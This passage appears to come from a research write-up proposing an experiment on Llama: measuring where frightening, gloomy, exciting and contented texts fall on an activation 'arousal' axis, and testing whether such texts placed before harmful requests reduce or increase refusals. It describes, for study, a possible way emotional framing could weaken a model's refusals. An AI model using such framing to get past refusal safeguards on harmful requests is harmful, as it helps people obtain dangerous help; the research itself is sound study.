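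An easy first step would be to give Llama the existing frightening stories and record where its activations fall on the arousal axis. If the stories lowered arousal, as the gloomy statements did, that would count against the hypothesis. If they raised it, researchers could place terrifying, gloomy, exciting and contented texts before the same harmful and harmless requests. The hypothesis predicts that the terrifying and exciting texts should reduce refusals, while the gloomy and contented ones should increase them.
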